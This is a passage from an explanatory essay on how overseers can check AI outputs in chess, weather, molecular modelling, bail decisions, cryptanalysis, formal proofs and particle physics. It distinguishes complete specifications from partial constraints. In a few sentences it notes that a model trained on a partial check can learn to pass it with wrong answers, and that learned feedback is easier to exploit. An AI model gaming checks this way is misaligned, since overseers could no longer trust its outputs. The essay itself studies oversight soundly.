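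The comparison is imperfect because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to reach the same day, each of which can add an error, and it also produced more fine-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore do not call its behaviour a true butterfly effect. They ran a cleaner test on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, made accurate forecasts without a butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables, at the finest time step, showed rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Both kinds were trained to minimize squared error, so averaging is probably not the main cause of the difference. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on coarse data learns how small-scale weather affects large-scale weather on average, without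 reproducing the fast growth of small-scale errors.

A network modelled on Pangu-Weather and trained to run backwards reconstructed past weather usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Physical simulations run backwards fail almost at once, because friction in reverse amplifies small errors. The network's success therefore appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics. But the law limits what one can calculate by reversing the equations. The past state did exist, and a network that has learned from forty years of weather may recover it another way. A tester who rejected the network on thermodynamic grounds would have rejected many correct answers.

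### Predicted molecules and forces

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict how proteins fit together with drugs and other molecules. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) calls a prediction physically valid if it has no basic geometric errors. Atoms must not overlap, bonds must have permitted shapes, and each molecule must have the right handedness, because many molecules have mirror-image forms that behave differently in the body. Apart from a term for certain bonds, training does not reward these programs for validity, and newer ones such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 still make these errors.

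Correct answers almost never break these rules, so an invalid prediction is wrong in at least some detail, but a valid prediction can still be badly wrong. Describing where a rigid drug molecule sits takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. The rules about bonds and handedness don't restrict any of the six, and the rule against overlaps excludes only placements where the drug collides with something. A prediction can therefore be valid even if it puts the drug in the wrong pocket, or upside down in the right one. Some newer methods move the atoms of an invalid prediction until it obeys the rules, but the rules provide no information about which pocket is correct.

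People can test more with a constraint on how an answer should change when the input changes. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a test with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Researchers reversed charges in a protein where ATP binds, which should have driven away the negatively charged ATP. The program still predicted nearly the same position for ATP, and its confidence did not fall much. The review takes this as a sign that such programs interpolate between known structures and have not learned the physics.

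The expectation is not strict, because a molecule can sometimes bind despite an unfavourable charge. The program also has to place every molecule somewhere, so it can only indicate that ATP doesn't bind by lowering its confidence. Still, the confidence should have dropped. This violation is unusual because the prediction for the natural protein may have been correct. The test showed that the program would probably have given that answer whatever the charges were. That matters little for proteins that resemble known ones, but it matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to know whether a new drug will bind to a mutated protein.

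Chemists also use learned models to calculate the forces between atoms and then simulate how the atoms move. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) compares two designs. A *conservative* model predicts a total energy and derives the forces from it, which guarantees that the forces conserve energy. Other models predict the forces directly, without that guarantee.

Suppose a spring pulls a ball towards a fixed centre while the ball circles it, and a model gets this pull exactly right but adds a push in the direction of travel that is 1% as strong. Over one lap of radius *r*, with pull *F*, the push adds 0.01 × *F* × 2π*r* of energy. The ball's total energy is *Fr*, half of it kinetic and half stored in the spring, so each lap adds about 6.3%, and the energy doubles in 11 laps. The model would still do very well on an ordinary accuracy score, since its forces are never off by more than 1%. In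 real models the errors point in many directions and partly cancel, so the drift would usually be slower.

Now suppose a second model makes the pull 1% too strong and adds no push. It conserves energy, but the ball circles 0.5% too fast. Its force errors are the same size as the first model's. A test of energy conservation catches only the first model because that model's errors accumulate, and accumulating errors do the most damage in a long simulation. "The dark side of the forces" suggests using direct predictions to speed up a simulation and a conservative model to keep it accurate.

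### Bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo on bail decisions, where people often disagree about the right answer. They used the records of 1,560 suspects, which the news organization ProPublica had collected to investigate a risk-scoring program called COMPAS. For each suspect they wrote ten variants with the same demographic details but a better or worse criminal record. A variant might have more prior crimes, or an arrest for a felony (a serious crime) instead of a misdemeanour (a minor one). For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

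Only suspects whom the model had first refused could produce this violation, so the rate among them was probably well above 5%. But each suspect had several worse variants, and the model's answers vary slightly even at its least random setting, so some of the 78 may be borderline cases that changed by chance. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model did better here than on forecasts because the records contain so few details that it could apply a simple rule.

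How strict the constraint is depends on what the decision is for. As a rule of fairness it is close to absolute, since no court could defend releasing someone because they had committed an extra crime. It is weaker as a rule about prediction. The prompts came from earlier research that asked people to predict whether a suspect would reoffend, and that risk need not rise with every entry on a record. An arrest for tax fraud, a felony, may be a weaker sign of danger than one for assault, which can be a misdemeanour. An overseer can therefore conclude that the pair of decisions is indefensible, but not that the model predicted reoffending wrongly. The overseer also cannot tell from the pair whether the refusal or the release was the mistake.

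Many bad models would pass this test. A model that refused everyone would never break the rule, and neither would one that decided by race or age alone, since the experiment held both constant. Catching the second kind requires a different constraint, for example that the decision stays the same when only the suspect's race changes.

In a second legal experiment, the result depended on which fact the testers reworded. A smaller language model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. When Fluri and colleagues reworded one randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only if it had been close to 50%. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of the predictions of "no violation" switched, compared with 7% of the predictions of "violation". An overseer without access to the model's internal weights could not have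 chosen that fact, and would have concluded that the model was stable.

### When violations went with worse answers

The four domains differ in what a violation revealed and in what kind of wrong answer could still pass.

| System and constraint | What a violation revealed | A wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine: equivalent positions have equal evaluations | One evaluation was wrong, often because the search was unfinished | The same misjudgement on both boards |
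| Weather model: mass, water and energy balance | Slow drift, partly inherited from the training data | Every storm in the wrong place |
| Weather model: tiny disturbances grow fast | Missing small-scale physics, but not a bad forecast | The 1-hour Pangu-Weather forecast after day two |
| Molecule: no overlaps, correct handedness | An impossible structure | A drug in the wrong pocket |
| Force model: energy stays constant | Errors that build up in a long simulation | A pull that is 1% too strong |
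| Bail: a worse record never helps | Two decisions that nobody could defend together | Refusing everyone |

Among systems that shared a design, those with fewer violations usually gave better answers. Leela with more search was stronger and more consistent, and FuXi with conservation was more accurate and more physically realistic, but Pangu-Weather was an exception. Across designs, the link was unreliable. Leela and Stockfish were equally strong but failed different checks, and the ordinary FuXi beat a physics-based forecast while breaking laws that physical simulations respect more closely. An overseer can therefore rely on violations more safely when judging whether a new version of a system is an improvement than when choosing between systems with different designs.

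## AI discoveries, how people checked them, and which constraints each domain offers

In 2026, AI systems helped people find several answers that experts had looked for and missed. People could check most of these answers without knowing how to find them. Some of the checks rule out every wrong answer, and others rule out only some.

### Numbers that multiply back

In 1991 the company RSA published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered cash prizes for finding the primes. The largest that anyone had factored before September 2026 was RSA-250, which has 250 digits and took a team several months and thousands of computers. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and wrote that it divides RSA-260. Hall points out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that anyone with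 a calculator that can handle such long numbers could confirm this with one division.

The division shows that the factor is correct regardless of how Lu found it, which he barely explained. He credited paper and pencil, perhaps as a joke. Hall wrote that Lu seemed to have used no AI, but noted conflicting reports from Cognition's own AI system. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by kjfriedo, credits graphics processors and AI agents.

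RSA-270 and RSA-896 were factored in the same month. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring the latter with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and prints the number and both primes. RSA-896 has 270 digits, but a reader can do a small part of the check by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. This test is weak by itself because it would miss a misprint in any earlier digit. Multiplying the full primes and comparing the result with RSA-896 would expose any misprint.

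### Where the curve seeds came from

Another puzzle dated from 2000, when the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of *elliptic curves*, mathematical objects used in much of modern encryption. With many of them it published a *seed*, a 160-bit string from which anyone can recompute part of the curve's definition. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had picked them to plant a weakness.

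The best available story about the origin of the NIST curve seeds came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who died in 2023. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes an account in which he hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the wording. Hashing turns a text into a number of fixed length, and is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the sentences. Anyone could reliably check a guess by hashing it and comparing the result with a seed, but people were testing the wrong candidates.

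According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude how the seeds were made, without mentioning the sentences, and Claude found the answer in less than 30 minutes. Someone had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock, then tried its output as seeds, 20 bytes at a time, until one gave an acceptable curve. No sentences were used.

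Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program that follows this procedure. From six starting times between May 1997 and April 1998, the program exactly reproduces ten published seeds, including those of five NIST curves.

Luck cannot explain the match. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and the slowest of the ten took 7,026 attempts from its starting time. Making that many attempts from every second would give about 4 × 10¹¹ candidates. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ strings of 160 bits, so the chance that any candidate would match a given seed by accident is about 3 in 10³⁷. The dates also fit the old story that Solinas made the seeds in 1997.

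The procedure that reproduces the seeds also yields 11 acceptable seeds that never appeared in a standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why someone skipped them. An overseer worried about a planted weakness can still put a limit on how much freedom the NSA had in choosing seeds. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 acceptable seeds, which gives about a billion combinations, or 30 bits of freedom. The technique that critics had proposed for planting a weakness used 70 bits.

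Other results in cryptography can't be checked this easily. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes weaknesses that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in a shortened version of the cipher AES. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* notes that years of expert review had missed both. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that human researchers later verified the results. A claim that an attack halves a key's strength is about how much work the attack would take, which no single multiplication can confirm. Someone has to follow the reasoning and could make a mistake in doing so.

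### A proof that a computer can check

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, more than 350 years after Fermat wrote the claim in a margin. Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that it contained an error, which Wiles repaired with his former student Richard Taylor. The published proof was about 129 pages long and took months to verify.

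Nobody had yet turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check from beginning to end. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London and others started such a project in 2024 and expected it to take years. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had done it in 11 days. 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report, gives the proof's length as about 13 million lines, including more than 30,000 intermediate theorems. The proof is written in Lean, a language for mathematics whose checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from results already proved.

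To trust the theorem, someone has to read its statement, but not the 13 million lines. If a typo had turned the equation into *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *a*ⁿ, Lean would have accepted a very short proof of a worthless theorem, because *b*ⁿ is never zero and so no positive numbers satisfy that equation either. Anthropic ran a program that compared Claude's statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and found that they match. Someone also has to check the axioms, since a proof that assumed the theorem as an axiom would pass too. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

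This kind of check does not depend on how the answer was produced. The Claude agents lost track of the project early on, and their failed attempts make up only about 7% of the final code, excluding boilerplate. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been formalizing a more modern proof, notes that Claude instead followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's original argument; Lean would have accepted either proof.

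### A formula in particle physics

*Gluons* are the particles that carry the strong force, and each has a *helicity* of plus or minus, which describes its spin relative to its motion. A *scattering amplitude* is a number from which physicists calculate how likely given particles are to collide and produce others. At the simplest level of approximation, physicists often presumed that the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon has negative helicity. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found that the argument for this fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a way they call "half-collinear". This can happen only with complex-valued momenta or in a space with two time dimensions, so no experiment can test the amplitude there.

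Guevara and colleagues worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons. The six-gluon expression has 32 terms. In the special case where one gluon decays into all the others, the expressions shrink to short products, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula for any number of gluons *n*:

*A*(1, …, *n*) = the product, for *m* from 2 to *n* − 1, of ½[*s*(*m*, *m* + 1) + *s*(1, 2…*m*)].

Here *s* is +1 or −1, the sign of a quantity computed from two momenta, and "2…*m*" stands for the combined momentum of gluons 2 to *m*. Each factor is therefore −1, 0 or 1, and so is the amplitude.

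A pattern that holds for small cases can fail for larger ones. If straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32. Guevara and colleagues therefore list conditions that amplitudes must satisfy for every *n*.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cyclicity | Moving the first gluon to the end of the order changes nothing |
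| Reflection | Reversing the order multiplies the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ |
| U(1) decoupling | If one gluon moves through every position among the others, the resulting amplitudes add up to zero |
| Kleiss–Kuijf relations | Other sums over reordered gluons are also zero |
| Weinberg's soft theorem | As one gluon's energy falls to zero, the amplitude becomes the one for the remaining gluons, times a known factor |
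| Berends–Giele recursion | Each amplitude follows from those for fewer gluons |

The soft theorem is a limiting case of the type Polya taught, and the formula makes the theorem easy to check for the last gluon. The momenta must add to zero, so the combined momentum of gluons 2 to *n* − 1 is minus the combined momentum of gluons 1 and *n*. The last factor in the product then becomes ½[*s*(*n* − 1, *n*) + *s*(*n*, 1)], which is the factor the theorem requires. The product of the other factors is the formula for *n* − 1 gluons.

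The first five conditions do not determine the amplitude. All five would hold if every amplitude were zero, as physicists had presumed for four or more gluons, or if every amplitude were twice its correct value. The three-gluon amplitude, which physicists already knew, excludes both possibilities. The recursion is a much stronger condition because, with its starting values, it determines every amplitude. An internal OpenAI model proved that the conjectured formula satisfies the recursion, and the authors checked the solution against it by hand.

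Later work fits the result. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) rederives that these amplitudes vanish for ordinary momenta when there are more than three gluons, and accepts that they are nonzero in the half-collinear case.

### Complete specifications and partial constraints

A *complete specification* is a condition that every correct answer meets and no wrong answer does. A *partial constraint* also holds for every correct answer but lets some wrong ones through. "These two primes multiply to RSA-896" is a complete specification of the factors, and so is Lean's acceptance of a proof for a given statement. The symmetries of the gluon amplitudes are partial constraints, while the recursion with its starting values specifies them completely. Reproducing the curve seeds is a complete specification for practical purposes because an accidental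 match is so unlikely.

A specification is complete only for the question it encodes. Multiplying the proposed factors of RSA-896 shows whether they are correct, but it doesn't predict how soon someone will factor the much larger numbers that protect online payments. Lean checks a proof against the theorem as typed, so it can confirm a theorem that a typing error has changed. The overseer still has to judge whether the question is the right one, but the question is usually short enough for a person to read.

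A complete specification remains just as good a test after a model is trained on it, because only correct answers satisfy it, whereas a partial constraint becomes a weaker test because the model can learn to satisfy it with wrong answers.

A specification can also be complete but useless to an overseer because it is impractical to test. For example, the best move in a chess position is the one that leads to the best result when both sides then play perfectly. No wrong move meets that definition, but nobody can test it in most positions because there are too many continuations to examine.

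### What each domain offers

AI systems have done well in mathematics and programming partly because computers can score their answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the recent gains of reasoning models to training on tasks where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. These automatic checks aren't available for creative writing, open-ended questions or complicated interactions with several acceptable outcomes. Developers often use learned scores for those tasks, and Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

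Software sits between the two. A program can have a full formal specification, but most have none, because nobody has written down everything that, for example, a good web browser must do. Programs usually have tests, which are anchors for a few inputs, and relations like those the students listed for their matrix and knapsack programs. The Fermat proof is a very large piece of code that meets a complete specification, but that specification is Fermat's theorem, which fits on one line.

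Yuan and colleagues call AI systems competitive with expert human forecasters at predicting events, which is consistent with the 2026 comparisons from ForecastBench and FutureEval. Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 separately forecast each alternative in sets where exactly one must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. The mean squared error of the total was 0.224, so the total typically missed 100% by about 47 percentage points. With four alternatives, a miss of that size puts at least one forecast off by about 12 points.

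Answers to legal and policy questions often have small parts with hard constraints. A case that a brief cites must exist, and the words it quotes must appear in the judgment. The spending in a government budget must equal its income plus its borrowing. An overseer can check these without judging whether the argument is persuasive or the budget wise. On the Colombian law questions described earlier, which had an answer key, the best model answered 90.5% correctly. A contested criminal sentence or a new housing policy has no answer key, so comparing AI systems with people on such questions means comparing opinions.

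People can state the fewest constraints on the choice of research direction. An overseer can require that a system's preferences form a consistent ranking, so that if it prefers project A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. With eight projects there are 28 pairs to compare and about 268 million possible sets of choices, of which 40,320 are consistent. The requirement excludes 99.98% of the sets, but it allows every possible ranking, including the one that puts the worst project first. The cases above are little help in judging how well AI systems choose research directions, because people chose the problems in those cases.

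The table combines these points with the earlier results on chess, weather and molecules.

| Domain | AI compared with people, late 2026 | Constraints a person can check | Hard or soft | Coverage, and what gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games (chess) | Engines play better than any person | Equivalent positions have equal evaluations; a claimed forced checkmate works against every defence | Hard | Colour swaps fit any position and miss shared misjudgements; forced checkmates are complete but rare |
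| Mathematics | Formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days; proved the gluon formula | Proof checker; symmetries, limits, known cases | Hard | Complete for any statement someone has formalized; conjectures without proofs get only partial checks |
| Software | Strong where tests can run | Tests, relations between outputs, formal specifications | Hard if the specification is right | Nearly every program has some; few have a full specification |
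| Cryptanalysis | Found flaws that years of expert review had missed | Factors multiply back; a recovered key works; a procedure reproduces published data | Hard | Complete for recovered secrets; estimates of an attack's cost need human reading |
| Weather | Match or beat the best physical simulations on most scores | Mass, water and energy budgets; balance of wind and pressure | Budgets hard, balance soft | Every forecast; storms in the wrong place get through |
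| Molecular structure | Predict shapes that people otherwise measure in a laboratory | No overlapping atoms, permitted bonds, right handedness | Nearly hard | Every prediction; a drug in the wrong pocket gets through |
| Event forecasting | Competitive with expert forecasters | Negations, alternatives, implications, conditional forecasts | Hard | Nearly every question; many coherent but wrong forecasts get through |
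| Legal and policy judgement | Up to 90.5% on questions with an answer key; no agreed score for contested ones | Citations exist; budgets add up; a worse criminal record never helps | Hard for facts and sums, disputed for decisions | Parts of most answers; the judgement itself gets through |
| Choice of research direction | People chose the problems in the cases above | Consistent ranking; cost within the budget | Hard | Every ranking; all consistent ones get through |

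### Formal answers and matters of judgement

One would expect the strongest constraints where answers are formal or physical, and the weakest where they depend on judgement. The two ends of the table fit this, since mathematics has proof checkers and the choice of research direction has almost no constraints.

The middle rows of the table fit less well. Chess is as formal as arithmetic, yet an overseer has only partial checks on most of an engine's evaluations. The laws of physics are hard constraints on the weather, but they fix only three global totals in a forecast of 4.2 million numbers. Hard constraints are common in every row, including the last, where they help least. The rows differ far more in how many wrong answers the constraints do not rule out.

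There are also exceptions among questions settled by judgement, and the curve seeds are the best example. How an official made some numbers in 1997 is a historical question, and people had approached it as historians do, by collecting recollections and weighing their credibility. But it had an almost perfect check, because the true account had to reproduce ten strings of 160 bits. The question of who wrote an anonymous pamphlet is also historical but usually has no such check, because many authors could have produced a similar text.

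So the subject of a question matters less than how much independent detail a correct answer must reproduce, and whether an overseer can easily make the comparison. Each seed supplied 160 bits of such detail, while a forecast and its negation supply only one equation for two numbers. Formal subjects often offer a lot of this detail, so the expected pattern roughly holds.

Fast feedback can make up for weak constraints. Each day's weather gives meteorologists millions of measurements to compare with earlier forecasts, so they can rely on a model even though nobody could have checked its individual forecasts beforehand. A prison policy may take a decade to show results, and by then so much else has changed that people still disagree about what the policy did.

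### Discoveries that reach the news

The successes in this section are a selected sample. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 factorizations and 1,000 social policies, and 100 of each are right. People can find the 100 right factorizations by multiplying, and the other 900 go unreported. They can't tell which 100 policies are good. Newspapers would therefore credit the system with 100 discoveries in one field and none in the other, though it was equally good at both. The companies that build the systems also wrote or co-wrote several of these accounts, and they have little reason to publish their models' failures.

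AI systems may also be better in the fields where checks are strongest, as we would expect if Yang and colleagues are right that training on checkable tasks produced much of the recent progress. We can't separate this effect from the selection effect using the list of confirmed discoveries, because both would produce the same list.

Selection can also preserve wrong answers. People can reject a wrong factor within a minute, but in a field without strong checks, a wrong answer can survive for years if it makes a good story. An insider had suggested that the seeds came from a joke about a raise for Bob and Jerry, which would have explained why nobody could find their source. This was the leading theory until someone ran the random number generator.
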